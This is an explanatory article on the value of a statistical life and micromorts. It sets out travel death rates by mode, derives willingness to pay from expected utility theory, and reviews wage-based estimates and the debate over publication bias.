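# The value of a statistical life, and how people price their own risk of death when choosing cars and ways to travel

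## What a statistical life is and how dangerous travel is

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying. To calculate it, economists take the amount people would pay for a small cut in the risk of death and divide it by the size of the cut. Governments use the result to judge whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. British officials call the same kind of figure the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). Most of the evidence comes from surveys and the extra pay for dangerous jobs, but some comes from what people spend on their own safety, for instance when they choose a car.

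The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015) gives an example in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*. Ten thousand people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so on average one of them will die. If each would pay $900 to eliminate the risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Dividing one person's $900 by the 1/10,000 risk gives the same figure. The VSL is the price each person puts on a small risk, scaled up to one expected death. It is not an amount that anyone in the group has offered to pay, and most of them could not afford it.

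Risks of this size are easier to handle in micromorts. A micromort, a unit devised by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Each person in Viscusi's example faces 100 micromorts and would pay $9 to remove each one. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, or $14.20 per micromort. A driver whose preferences matched this official average would pay up to $142 for a device that cut the risk of driving by ten micromorts.

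### Statistical, anonymous and identified lives

Many people find it cold to put such a figure on safety because it looks like a price on a person. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, examines the standard reply that a statistical life is not a person. Miners trapped underground are identified lives, because everyone knows who is in danger, and the authorities rarely even mention the cost of a rescue. A statistical life, in Wolff's account, is an accounting fiction that adds up many small reductions in risk across many people, each as ordinary as buying a smoke alarm.

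The economist Michael Jones-Lee used the term "anonymous life" for a case between the two. Suppose one person in a population of a million is certain to die of some hazard, but nobody can tell who. If each of the million instead faces an independent one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but the actual number can vary. There is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, about a 37% chance that one person dies, and about a 26% chance that two or more die.

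Wolff doubts that this difference matters much in practice. The person at risk faces one micromort either way. Where the number of deaths is steady from year to year, officials know roughly how many people will die next year, but not who they will be. In Great Britain, for example, road collisions killed 1,602 people in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), and 1,538 in 2025, according to the road safety charity Brake.

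He gives more weight to the difference between a steady stream of deaths and a catastrophe. If a nuclear plant had one accident every 100,000 years, and that accident killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be one death a year, the same as for a hazard that kills one person every year. Yet it is far from obvious that the two should be treated the same way. The VSL suits independent risks, which include most road deaths. It suits airline deaths less well, because many happen at once.

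In a 2001 document that Wolff quotes, the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, gave the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) as £1,000,000. This meant only that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death. The regulator explicitly denied that the figure was the value of a life. The figure also did not measure what a court should award a bereaved family, or what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

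Wolff's version of Russian roulette shows why the second kind of figure can't be inferred from the first. Someone might accept £1 to play once with a fair gun that has two million chambers and one bullet, which implies a VSL of £2 million. With two chambers the risk is a million times greater, so if the price rose in proportion, the same person should play for £1 million. Wolff finds it hard to call a refusal irrational, and so would most people. For certain death there may be no sufficient sum at all, because money is of little use to someone about to die. The VSL is a price per unit of risk that holds while the risk is small. Multiplying it up to one whole death gives a total for a group and doesn't predict what any member would accept in exchange for certain death.

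### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Governments first used an older method, often called the human capital approach, which valued a death by the earnings or output that the economy lost. The British department in charge of road-building still used it in the early 1970s. The method is coherent, but a retired person's death costs nothing under it, and the death of someone who is both retired and ill can count as a saving. Wolff's deeper objection is that lost output is a consequence of a particular death, whereas a safety measure gives people a lower risk, which they value for themselves. For example, a woman of eighty with no future earnings may still pay a lot for a safer staircase.

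Economists developed the replacement within a few years. Jacques Drèze, a Belgian economist, stated the basic idea in 1962. In 1968 the American economist Thomas Schelling, in his essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", proposed valuing safety projects by what the people at risk would pay for them. Jones-Lee, then a doctoral student at the University of York, published a similar paper in January 1969 and later developed the first formal theory. Ezra Mishan, who wrote an influential textbook on cost–benefit analysis, made the same case in 1971, apparently without knowing of Jones-Lee's paper.

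American regulators accepted the VSL later, partly through Viscusi's work. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. The agency considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted a "cost of death" made up of lost earnings and medical bills, which in effect put a very low value on each life. By that measure the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. OSHA appealed, and Viscusi recalculated the benefits with a VSL of $3 million, about ten times the agency's figure. The benefits now exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule. Viscusi acknowledges that agencies probably liked the new method partly because it made the estimated benefits of their rules ten times larger.

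Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay for a reduction in risk. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to bear an increase. Standard theory predicts that the two are nearly equal for small changes in risk. Viscusi reports that wage data support this prediction, but Wolff points out that people who answer hypothetical questions usually demand more than they would pay.

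Revealed preference means inferring values from what people do, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay or spending more on a safer used car. Stated preference means inferring them from what people say in surveys. Revealed preference can mislead because a buyer who pays extra for a safer car may be paying partly for the brand, or may be wrong about which car is safer. A survey can hold the brand fixed and tell people the risk, but respondents don't spend real money.

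### Death risk by mode of travel

To use a price per micromort, a traveller needs to know how many micromorts a journey involves, and official statistics give a fair idea. The table shows deaths per billion miles, which equals micromorts per 1,000 miles. The British figures for 2024 come from the Department for Transport. The rounded figures for 2025 come from Brake, which took them from the department's newer tables. The American figures for road and rail come from USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, a compilation of federal data, and are converted here from deaths per 100 million passenger miles.

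The best source for scheduled airlines is *Comparative Risk Metrics for U.S. Commercial Aviation* (Berezovski, 2026), an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that pools data from 2016 to 2025. AviationPros reported its main rates and noted that the university's safety center receives money from Boeing, though Boeing took no part in the study.

| Mode | Great Britain, 2024 | Great Britain, 2025 | United States |
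|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 115.2 | 128 | 306 (2023) |
| Walking | 26.4 | 24 | – |
| Cycling | 23.3 | 22 | – |
| Car | 2.7 | 2 | 5.3 (2023; includes passenger trucks) |
| Bus | 1.5 | 3 | 0.9 (2024; public buses) |
| Train | – | – | 0.1 (2023; Amtrak and commuter rail); 1.9 (2024; subways, streetcars and other transit) |
| Scheduled flight | – | – | 0.011 (2016–2025) |

At $14.20 per micromort, the risk of dying while traveling 1,000 miles in the United States comes to about $75 in a car and about $4,300 on a motorcycle.

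Each rate in the table counts only deaths among people travelling by that mode, and leaves out anyone they hit. In Great Britain in 2024, 692 car occupants died, but 1,251 people died in collisions that involved a car. Counting all of them would raise the car rate from 2.7 to about 4.9. The difference is smaller for bicycles. For 2025, road.cc (2026) gives 25 deaths per billion miles in all crashes involving a bicycle, and 22 for cyclists alone. The walking rate also leaves out pedestrians who die in falls, such as by slipping on ice, because the department's records cover only collisions involving at least one motor vehicle, bicycle or horse rider.

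Total deaths for railways and aviation can mislead in the opposite direction, by making passenger travel look more dangerous than it is. Accidents on EU railways killed 750 people in 2024, excluding 2,357 suicides, according to Railway News' *EU Railway Fatalities Drop*. About two-thirds of those 750 were on the tracks without permission, and hardly any of the deaths reflect the danger of riding a train. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports 321 deaths in American civil aviation that year, none of them involving scheduled airlines. Three hundred were aboard general aviation aircraft, which are largely private planes.

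The British and American columns also measure distance differently. The American rates use passenger miles, while the British rates use vehicle miles, except for pedestrians, for whom the department uses miles walked. A car carrying two people covers two passenger miles for every vehicle mile, so the British car rate somewhat overstates the risk to each occupant. The bus rate overstates it much more. If the average bus carried ten people, the 2024 rate would be 0.15 using passenger miles, instead of 1.5.

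An older set of European Commission figures avoids the problem by measuring every mode in deaths per passenger kilometre. For the EU in 2019, the International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics* lists 0.08 deaths per billion passenger kilometres by air, 0.09 by rail, 0.24 by bus or coach, 2.52 by car and 36.41 by motorcycle or moped. This ranking looks reliable.

The exact figures for the safest modes are much less certain, because they rest on very few deaths. Three bus and coach occupants died in Great Britain in 2024, so the apparent doubling of the rate a year later is almost no evidence that buses became more dangerous. The American rate for Amtrak and commuter rail rests on a single death. Airline figures have the same problem and swing from year to year, which is why Berezovski pooled ten years. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, put the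 worldwide fatality risk at 0.06 per million flights in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025. Even the American car rate is unsettled, since Berezovski's study gives 6.9 deaths per billion miles and USAFacts gives 5.3.

Choosing whether to measure risk per mile or per trip is harder, and the choice can change the ranking. In the British data, walking is about ten times as dangerous as driving per mile, but people walk short distances. A half-mile walk to a shop carries about 0.013 micromorts, while a 20-mile drive to a bigger one carries about 0.054, four times as much. Risk per mile is the better measure for comparing two ways of covering the same route, but a choice between a near destination and a far one depends on the risk of the whole trip.

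The risk of flying should be measured per trip for a different reason. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett (2019) writes that the length and duration of a flight are "virtually unrelated to mortality risk". A 300-mile flight is about as risky as a 2,500-mile one, so a single rate per mile makes the shorter flight look safer than it is. MIT News reports that Barnett prefers deaths per boarding because that is the fraction of passengers who died.

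Berezovski's study found one death per 97 million boardings on US airlines, according to AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective*. That is about 0.01 micromorts per boarding, so a passenger who changes planes takes the risk twice. The study also found that a highway bus is nine times as dangerous per mile as an airliner. But a bus passenger has to travel about 100 miles to accumulate 0.01 micromorts, so the bus is safer than flying for any shorter journey.

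All of these figures are averages, and most travellers' risks differ from them. Worldwide, passengers faced one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, roughly seven times the American risk. Barnett notes that hardly any country had a risk close to an earlier world average. On British roads, the Department for Transport's counts for 2024 work out to about 1.3 deaths of all road users per billion vehicle miles on motorways, 4.7 on urban roads and 6.3 on rural ones. Two commuters who drive the same car the same distance on different roads may therefore face quite different risks.

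## How expected utility turns a small risk into a price

The VSL comes from a simple model of a person who trades money for safety. The model uses expected utility theory, in which people give each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. This approach goes back to Drèze and to Jones-Lee's *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury* (1974). *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Andersson and Treich, 2009) sets out the standard version, which covers a single period such as a year.

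### Deriving the formula

Let p be the person's risk of death during the period and w their wealth, meaning everything they have to spend over the rest of their life. Let u_a(w) be the utility of that wealth if they live and u_d(w) its utility if they die, which comes from leaving money to heirs. Their expected utility is:

(1 − p)·u_a(w) + p·u_d(w)

The model assumes that being alive is better than being dead at any level of wealth, and that an extra dollar is worth more to the living. It also assumes that an extra dollar never adds more utility to a rich person than to a poor one.

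Now suppose a safety device cuts the risk by a small amount, ε, and costs C dollars. The device moves a probability of ε from death to life, so expected utility rises by:

ε·[u_a(w) − u_d(w)]

The buyer also has C dollars less, whether they live or die. Write u_a′(w) for the utility of one more dollar if alive and u_d′(w) for its utility if dead. The payment then lowers expected utility by about:

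C·[(1 − p)·u_a′(w) + p·u_d′(w)]

The most the person would pay is the C that makes the loss equal to the gain. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for C/ε gives the VSL:

VSL = [u_a(w) − u_d(w)] / [(1 − p)·u_a′(w) + p·u_d′(w)]

The top of the fraction is the utility of being alive minus the utility of being dead. The bottom is the utility of one more dollar, averaged over living and dying. Dividing the top by the bottom converts the benefit of survival into dollars. The units of utility cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure utility.

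### A worked example

Someone with $1 million and no heirs might have a utility of ln(w/10,000) if alive, where w is wealth, and 0 if dead. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility while the person is alive. With only $10,000, this person would find life no better than death.

At $1 million of wealth, utility is ln(100), or about 4.6, and one more dollar adds a millionth of a unit. The VSL at a negligible risk is therefore about $4.6 million. This is more than four times what the person owns, but they only ever pay a small fraction of it.

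The formula holds only for very small changes in risk. For larger ones, the exact price is the amount that leaves expected utility unchanged. The most someone would pay to remove a risk of p is the C that makes ln((w − C)/10,000) equal to (1 − p)·ln(100), their expected utility with the risk. The least they would accept to take on a new risk of p is the P that makes (1 − p)·ln((w + P)/10,000) equal to ln(100), their utility without it.

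| Risk of death | Most they would pay to remove it | Payment per expected death prevented | Least they would take to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $4.61 | $4.6 million | $4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $460 | $4.6 million | $461 |
| 1% | $45,000 | $4.5 million | $47,600 |
| 10% | $369,000 | $3.7 million | $668,000 |
| 50% | $900,000 | $1.8 million | $99 million |
| Certain death | $990,000 | $990,000 | No finite sum |

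Wealth limits willingness to pay, because people can't pay more than they have. The person in this example has $1 million and would rather be dead than have less than $10,000, so they would pay at most $990,000. The payment per expected death falls as the risk grows, because each additional dollar is harder to give up.

WTA has no such cap, because someone else provides the money. It also rises quickly with risk, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last and the person only enjoys it if they survive. For a 90% risk, this person would need about a trillion trillion dollars. Under some other utility curves, no amount of money could double a person's utility, so no sum would compensate them for a 50% risk. Expected utility therefore supports Wolff's view of Russian roulette with two chambers.

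The philosopher John Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, bases an objection on the bottom row of the table. Suppose a government project will kill a few people, and a computer has put their names in a sealed box. If anyone opened the box, the victims would refuse any finite sum, and the project would fail a test based on compensation. If the box stays shut, everyone faces a small risk and accepts a small payment, so the project passes even though it kills the same people. Broome thinks this takes unfair advantage of ignorance. He concludes that compensation in money can't settle whether such a project is right, not that every such project is wrong.

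This is a serious objection to adding up payments across a population and treating the total as full compensation. It is a weaker objection to using the VSL to price one's own risk, because a driver must decide whether to make a journey without being able to find out beforehand if it will kill her. If she refused every risk of death at any price, she could never drive.

### Why payments should be nearly proportional to small risks

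The person in the example would pay $460.41 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $920.61, almost exactly double, to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000. A payment of a few hundred dollars barely changes how much a millionaire values the next dollar, so the second unit of safety is worth almost as much as the first. This result hardly depends on using a logarithm, because any smooth utility curve is close to a straight line over such a small change in wealth.

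For the same reason, willingness to pay and willingness to accept should be nearly equal when the risk is small. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, they differ by 26 cents. Andersson and Treich note that a gap can also arise when the safety on offer has no close substitute.

Economists can check survey answers for near-proportionality, and many surveys fail this check. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suspect that people struggle to grasp reductions as small as 1 in 100,000. They propose asking about more easily understood reductions of several percentage points, then correcting the answers. The correction is needed because a large payment uses up the respondent's budget and a large reduction requires a high starting risk, which itself changes WTP. They tested the method on simulated respondents, so it is still unproven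 on real ones.

The same problem affects public health programmes that prevent large risks. Cardoso and Dahis (2024) note in *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* that analysts usually multiply the VSL by the number of deaths avoided, which is inaccurate when each person's risk changes a lot. In the example, multiplying $4.6 million by a 10% risk gives about $460,000, but the person would pay only $369,000.

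### Wealth

Richer people should have a higher VSL. They have more to lose by dying, which raises the top of the formula, and each dollar matters less to them, which tends to lower the bottom. If the person in the example had $2 million, their VSL would be $10.6 million, about 2.3 times as high.

The size of the effect depends on the utility curve. Andersson and Treich also consider utility proportional to wealth, w, raised to the power 1 − γ, with γ between 0 and 1. With no heirs and a negligible risk, the VSL is then w/(1 − γ), which rises in proportion to wealth and is never less than wealth. If w stands for lifetime earnings, the older human capital approach gives a value of only w, which would usually be too low.

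In theory, more cautious people don't necessarily have a higher VSL. Andersson and Treich report that greater aversion to financial risk raises the VSL when money is worthless after death, as in the example, but that the effect is ambiguous in general.

The model can show how the VSL should vary, but its size has to come from data. The size depends on the point below which a person no longer finds life worth living, which nobody can observe directly. If the person in the example found life worth living down to $1,000 instead of $10,000, their VSL would be $6.9 million instead of $4.6 million.

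### Baseline risk and the dead-anyway effect

Someone who is likely to die soon has little reason to save money. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. In the formula, a higher p doesn't change the numerator, but it puts more weight on u_d′, the value of an extra dollar after death. Because u_d′ is low, the denominator shrinks and the VSL rises.

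With no heirs, the VSL in the example is $4.6 million divided by the chance of survival. It is $9.2 million at a baseline risk of 50% and $46 million at 90%. *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts to Determine the Value of Human Life* (Linnerooth, 1975) shows that, in a similar model, the VSL grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. These values can exceed the $990,000 limit on the total payment because they are rates for tiny reductions in risk.

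Pratt and Zeckhauser describe an opposing "high-payment" effect. When a risk falls on one person, that person pays for the whole reduction and becomes poorer with every dollar spent. In the example, 1,000 people who each face a risk of 1 in 10,000 would together pay about $460,000 to remove it. One person facing a 10% risk would pay $369,000, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

The dead-anyway effect dominates when the reduction is small and the starting risk is high. Cutting a risk from 90% to 89.9% is worth about $44,600 to the person in the example, while cutting it from 0.1% to zero is worth only $4,600. Pratt and Zeckhauser found both patterns when they spread one expected death over different shares of a group of 100 people. As more people shared the risk, total WTP rose if the intervention cut the risk by a quarter but fell if it cut the risk by a tenth.

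Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should remove the dead-anyway effect before using willingness to pay (WTP) to set budgets. A dying patient spends freely because the money is nearly worthless to them, but public money comes from people who will probably live to use it. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would choose before they knew their own wealth or risk, and conclude that people in that position wouldn't want society to spend as freely as a dying patient does.

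Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980), in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities*, concluded that there is "no unique value per life saved", because WTP depends on the initial risk. But for everyday travel, this effect is tiny. If a driver's annual risk doubled from 100 to 200 micromorts, their VSL would rise by about 0.01% under the formula.

Other risks of death can raise or lower the VSL. Suppose a cyclist might also die of heart disease. If the two risks are independent, a helmet helps only if heart disease doesn't kill the cyclist anyway, so safety is worth less. The dead-anyway effect makes money worth less too. The two changes cancel exactly if the cyclist has no heirs, but with heirs the VSL falls. If the risks are mutually exclusive, everyone the helmet saves survives the period, so the benefit doesn't shrink. Money is still worth less, so the VSL rises.

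### Heirs and insurance

Caring about heirs makes death less bad financially, because the money still does some good. If the person in the example valued leaving an estate half as much as living to spend it, so that u_d is half of u_a, their VSL at a negligible risk would fall by half, to $2.3 million. Parents may also put a higher value on being alive to raise their children, which would raise the VSL again.

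Concern for heirs can also reverse the dead-anyway effect. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, consider someone whose income stops at death and who can't buy life insurance. A young parent with a good salary and few savings is a plausible case. An extra dollar might matter more to the bereaved family than to the parent now, contrary to the assumption that money is worth more to the living. As the risk of death rises, the parent has more reason to keep money for the family and will pay less for each unit of safety.

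Access to fair insurance doesn't restore the original result for everyone. Breyer and Felder find that for a risk-averse person with no heirs, who would put their savings into an annuity (a contract that pays an income for life), the VSL still rises with baseline risk, but for a different reason. A shorter expected life makes the annuity cheaper and the person richer. For someone buying life insurance, a higher risk makes cover more expensive and the person poorer, so the VSL falls.

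### Age

Andersson and Treich find no theoretical support for the common expectation that the VSL declines steadily with age. Older people have fewer years to lose, but age also changes how much money people have and how many years it must last.

Suppose, for simplicity, that someone has no heirs, earns no interest, and will live T more years if they survive today, spending c dollars in each. If u(c) is the utility of a year's spending, their VSL is T·u(c)/u′(c). The factor u(c)/u′(c) is the value of a statistical life year (VSLY), the value of one expected year of life. Someone with half as many years left and the same annual spending has half the VSL. But if they have the same total to spend over half the time, they can spend more each year, so each year is worth more. With logarithmic utility, their VSL is higher than that of the person with more years left.

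Shepard and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Survival versus Consumption*, used 1978 earnings to calculate how willingness to pay changes with age for an average, financially independent American man. In their "Robinson Crusoe" case, where he can't buy annuities and has to be self-sufficient, his willingness to pay, expressed per life, rises from $500,000 at age 20 to $1,250,000 at 40, and then declines. A man of 20 has the most years ahead of him but little money yet, and he can't spend his future salary on safety today. The dollar amounts are long out of date, but models of this kind often produce the same rise and fall. The pattern depends on how easily people can borrow and insure, so it is weak evidence about what any particular 60-year-old would pay.

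### If people distort probabilities

Experiments suggest that people treat a change of one percentage point differently depending on the starting probability, although everything so far assumes that they don't. Pratt and Zeckhauser cite a question by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. People see less value in reducing the number of bullets from four to three than from one to zero. Expected utility implies that the person in the example would instead pay more to remove one of four bullets ($785,000) than to remove the only one ($536,000).

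Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains such answers with probability weighting. People are very sensitive to changes near impossibility and near certainty, and much less so in between. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2006), in *Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted*, rewrote the VSL formula to allow for this. If π(1 − p) is the weight a person gives to a survival chance of 1 − p, then:

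VSL = π′(1 − p)·[u_a(w) − u_d(w)] / [π(1 − p)·u_a′(w) + (1 − π(1 − p))·u_d′(w)]

The new term in the numerator, π′, is the slope of the weighting curve, or how much the weight changes for a small change in probability. Under expected utility it is always 1. When survival is almost certain, it is much larger, so people pay more for safety.

It isn't clear how much more. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt put the slope at about 3.8 for a baseline risk of 0.5%, but urge caution because the experiment behind their curve didn't include probabilities that small. The figure also appears to be a mistake. With the parameters in their companion paper, *Survival risks, intertemporal consumption, and insurance* (2006), the slope is about 3.8 at a 0.5% chance of survival and about 6.5 at a 0.5% risk of death. The companion paper adds saving and annuities to the model. It finds that, with the utility curve held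 fixed, probability weighting makes WTP almost six times as high when the chance of survival is 99%, but lowers it when the chance is below 81%.

At the risks of travel, the same curve gives absurd results. The person in the example would pay about $37,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, instead of $460. But the shape of the curve may explain some of what surveys find. Removing a risk of 2 in 10,000 would be worth only about 1.4 times as much as removing a risk half that size, so even for small risks, payments would no longer be proportional to the risk removed. WTP for a given reduction would also fall as the baseline risk rose. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt note that a 1987 survey by V. Kerry Smith and William Desvousges found this pattern. Breyer and Felder's example of a family without life insurance could also explain it, so the survey doesn't show which account is right.

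Prospect theory also holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A person who accepts a new risk loses safety and gains money, while a person who buys protection loses money and gains safety. If losses count about double in both cases, WTA will be well above WTP even for one micromort, a risk so small that expected utility predicts almost no gap.

Probability weighting may describe how people choose, but it gives inconsistent prices because the price of a risk depends on how people group it with other risks. Under Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt's curve, the person in the example would pay about $3,300 to remove a single micromort if they considered it alone, but about $68 if they considered it as one of 1,000 micromorts they faced that year. Expected utility gives $4.61 in both cases.

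## Estimating the value from wages, and the US official figure

Most American estimates of the VSL come from the labour market. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that unpleasant or dangerous jobs have to pay more to attract workers. Occasionally the extra pay is explicit, as in Viscusi's example of elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo, who received an extra $1,000 a year because elephants pose the greatest risk to zookeepers. Usually it is mixed in with everything else that determines a wage, and economists have to separate it out.

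### From a wage to a VSL

They do this with a hedonic regression, a statistical model that splits a price or wage into amounts for each characteristic, including risk. The usual version is:

ln(wage) = a + b·(death rate) + (effects of other characteristics) + error

The death rate is the number of deaths at work each year per 100,000 workers in that kind of job. The other characteristics include the worker's age, education, region, union membership and broad occupation. The coefficient b is the proportional difference in pay between otherwise similar workers whose jobs differ by one death per 100,000. To turn it into a VSL, economists multiply it by the average hourly wage, by the 2,000 hours in a full-time year, and by 100,000:

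VSL = b × wage × 2,000 × 100,000

Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2005), in *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life*, applied this to 2,108 American men whom a national survey followed between 1993 and 2001. Their average wage was $21.04 an hour in 2001 dollars. In a simple comparison of all the men, b was 0.0038, so a job with one more death per 100,000 paid 0.38% more. That is about 8 cents an hour, or $160 a year, for ten extra micromorts, which gives a price of $16 per micromort and a VSL of $16 million.

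The men's jobs carried an average risk of about 59 micromorts a year. At $16 per micromort, this risk would account for about $950 of an average annual wage of $42,000. Wages vary far more than that for other reasons, so a small flaw in the data or the controls can change the estimate a lot.

### Mismeasured risk

Nobody knows the exact danger of one person's job, so researchers use the average for an industry or occupation. This gives some people the wrong risk. A mining company's accountant, for instance, may be recorded with a miner's risk and an accountant's pay. Random errors of this kind pull b towards zero, because they mix safe jobs in with dangerous ones and so shrink the measured difference in pay between them.

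Older studies had poor data on deaths, some of it from voluntary reports by a sample of firms. The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, whose figures start in 1992, aims to count every death at work in the United States, and its staff check each one against sources such as death certificates and workers' compensation reports. Kniesner and colleagues used the census to calculate death rates for 720 combinations of industry and occupation. Some of these groups are small, so one bad accident can make a safe job look deadly for a year, and the researchers also averaged the deaths over three years and over 11. The estimates rose, as expected if random error had lowered the measured premium.

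### Unobserved skill and job changers

Differences between workers are harder to deal with, and economists have disagreed about which way they bias the result. Hwang, Reed and Hubbard argued in 1992 that highly productive people give up some of the pay they could earn to get safer jobs. Dangerous jobs then go to people who would earn less anywhere, so comparing wages understates the extra pay for risk. They calculated that the usual estimates could be as much as 90% too low.

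Shogren and Stamland argued in 2002 that the estimates are too high, because some workers are better than others at avoiding accidents. An employer has to pay enough to attract the last worker it needs, who may be less skilled at staying safe. Suppose that worker faces a risk of 2 in 10,000 and wants $1,000 to bear it, which implies a VSL of $5 million. If the average risk in the job is only 1 in 10,000, a researcher who divides $1,000 by the average will get $10 million.

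Kniesner and colleagues tested these arguments by following the same men over time and comparing changes in each man's pay with changes in the death rate of his job. Many of the changes in death rate came from men moving to a different kind of work. Anything about a man that stayed the same, such as his talent, carefulness or taste for danger, does not affect the comparison. The table gives the resulting VSLs in millions of 2001 dollars.

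| Method | Deaths in one year | Three-year average | 11-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men, pooled | 16.0 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Same man over time | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Same man over time, with controls for broad industry | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Following the same men over time cut the estimate by about two-thirds, which supports Shogren and Stamland's argument. But part of the fall may come from random errors in the death rate, which distort the estimate more when researchers look only at changes. Kniesner and colleagues could reduce this problem but not remove it. The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error on the $5.3 million figure implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $2 million to $9 million.

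The same group later got similar results. In *Pinning Down the Value of Statistical Life*, Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2007) narrowed the range of earlier estimates from about $0.5–21 million to $5.5–7.5 million. The version published in 2012 widened the range to $4–10 million.

Job changers can also show whether WTA exceeds WTP, because some move to a more dangerous job for higher pay and others take a pay cut for a safer one. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates*, found no statistically significant difference between the two, as expected utility theory predicts. Their baseline estimates were $7.7 million and $8.3 million in 2001 dollars.

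### Working conditions and the case against a danger premium

Following one man from job to job doesn't solve every problem, because a new job changes more than his risk of death. Someone who leaves a shop for a building site may also have to work in noise and bad weather, and may join an industry that pays everyone well. A researcher who doesn't control for these differences will count any extra pay they bring as pay for danger.

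The last row of the table suggests that this matters, because controlling for broad industry lowered the estimates by more than a third. Kniesner and colleagues couldn't control for detailed industry because they measured risk by industry and occupation, so such controls would have left no variation in risk to study.

It is reasonable to doubt how much of the wage premium for deadlier jobs is payment for the risk of death, but some critics reject the method altogether. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, endorses the economist Peter Dorman's view that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. That goes too far, since the premium in the study of job changers stayed statistically significant after the industry controls.

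Workers can only demand extra pay for dangers they know about. If they notice only half of the extra risk in a job, a study that uses the true death rate will estimate their VSL at half its real value. Workers may also know things the researcher doesn't, such as that a foreman is careless. When Kniesner and colleagues allowed wages to adjust gradually, their long-run estimates were $8.1 million to $10.3 million, about 40% above the short-run ones. The gap may arise because workers are slow to learn about risks or to change jobs.

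Estimating the value from wages also requires that workers have other jobs to go to, because an employer with little competition might not have to pay anything extra for danger. Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025), in *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, conclude that such market power has not lowered the estimates. *The Value of Statistical Life and Quantification of Labor Market Frictions* (2026) instead proposes using VSL studies to measure how badly labour markets handle deadly risks, and so how much a safety rule could improve on them.

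### Whose value the wage studies measure

The 2005 study covered male heads of household aged 18 to 65 and left out farm workers and the armed forces. Wage studies provide little evidence about children or retired people. Workers who mind danger least also tend to take the most dangerous jobs. Viscusi reports VSLs far below $9 million for people in high-risk jobs and $20 million or more for some in safer ones.

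The type of death seems less of a problem for transport. Vehicle crashes cause a large share of deaths at work, and Viscusi reports that VSLs estimated from the risk of these crashes are similar to those for other fatal accidents on the job. In Britain, wage estimates have been so unstable that officials rely on surveys instead.

### Selective publication

All of this assumes that the published studies are a fair sample of the results researchers obtained. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating The Value Of A Statistical Life*, studied choices about road safety and found that publication bias and omitted variables had severely biased the estimates. They suspected the same of other VSL research.

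Publication bias arises because a negative VSL looks like a mistake, and a result that isn't statistically significant is hard to publish. Small studies sometimes produce estimates that are much too low or much too high. If only the high ones are published, the published average will be too high.

Researchers can test for this by checking whether less precise studies report larger values. If they do, a regression can estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. In *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) applied this correction to the preferred estimates from 39 studies. It cut the average wage-based VSL by 70–80%, giving a corrected value of $1.1 million.

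Viscusi replied in two articles. The first, *The Role of Publication Selection Bias*, found higher corrected values in studies that used the census of workplace deaths. The second, *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* (2017), compared the best estimate from each of 68 studies with all 1,025 estimates in those studies. The table gives average VSLs in millions of 2015 dollars.

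| Estimates included | Before correction | After correction | After correction, census data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,025 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 11.4 |
| Best one from each study | 12.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Viscusi concludes that most of the apparent bias comes from choosing a "best" estimate, since authors may favour a figure close to what referees and editors expect. On this view, the full set of estimates is more trustworthy, and the values that American agencies use are about right.

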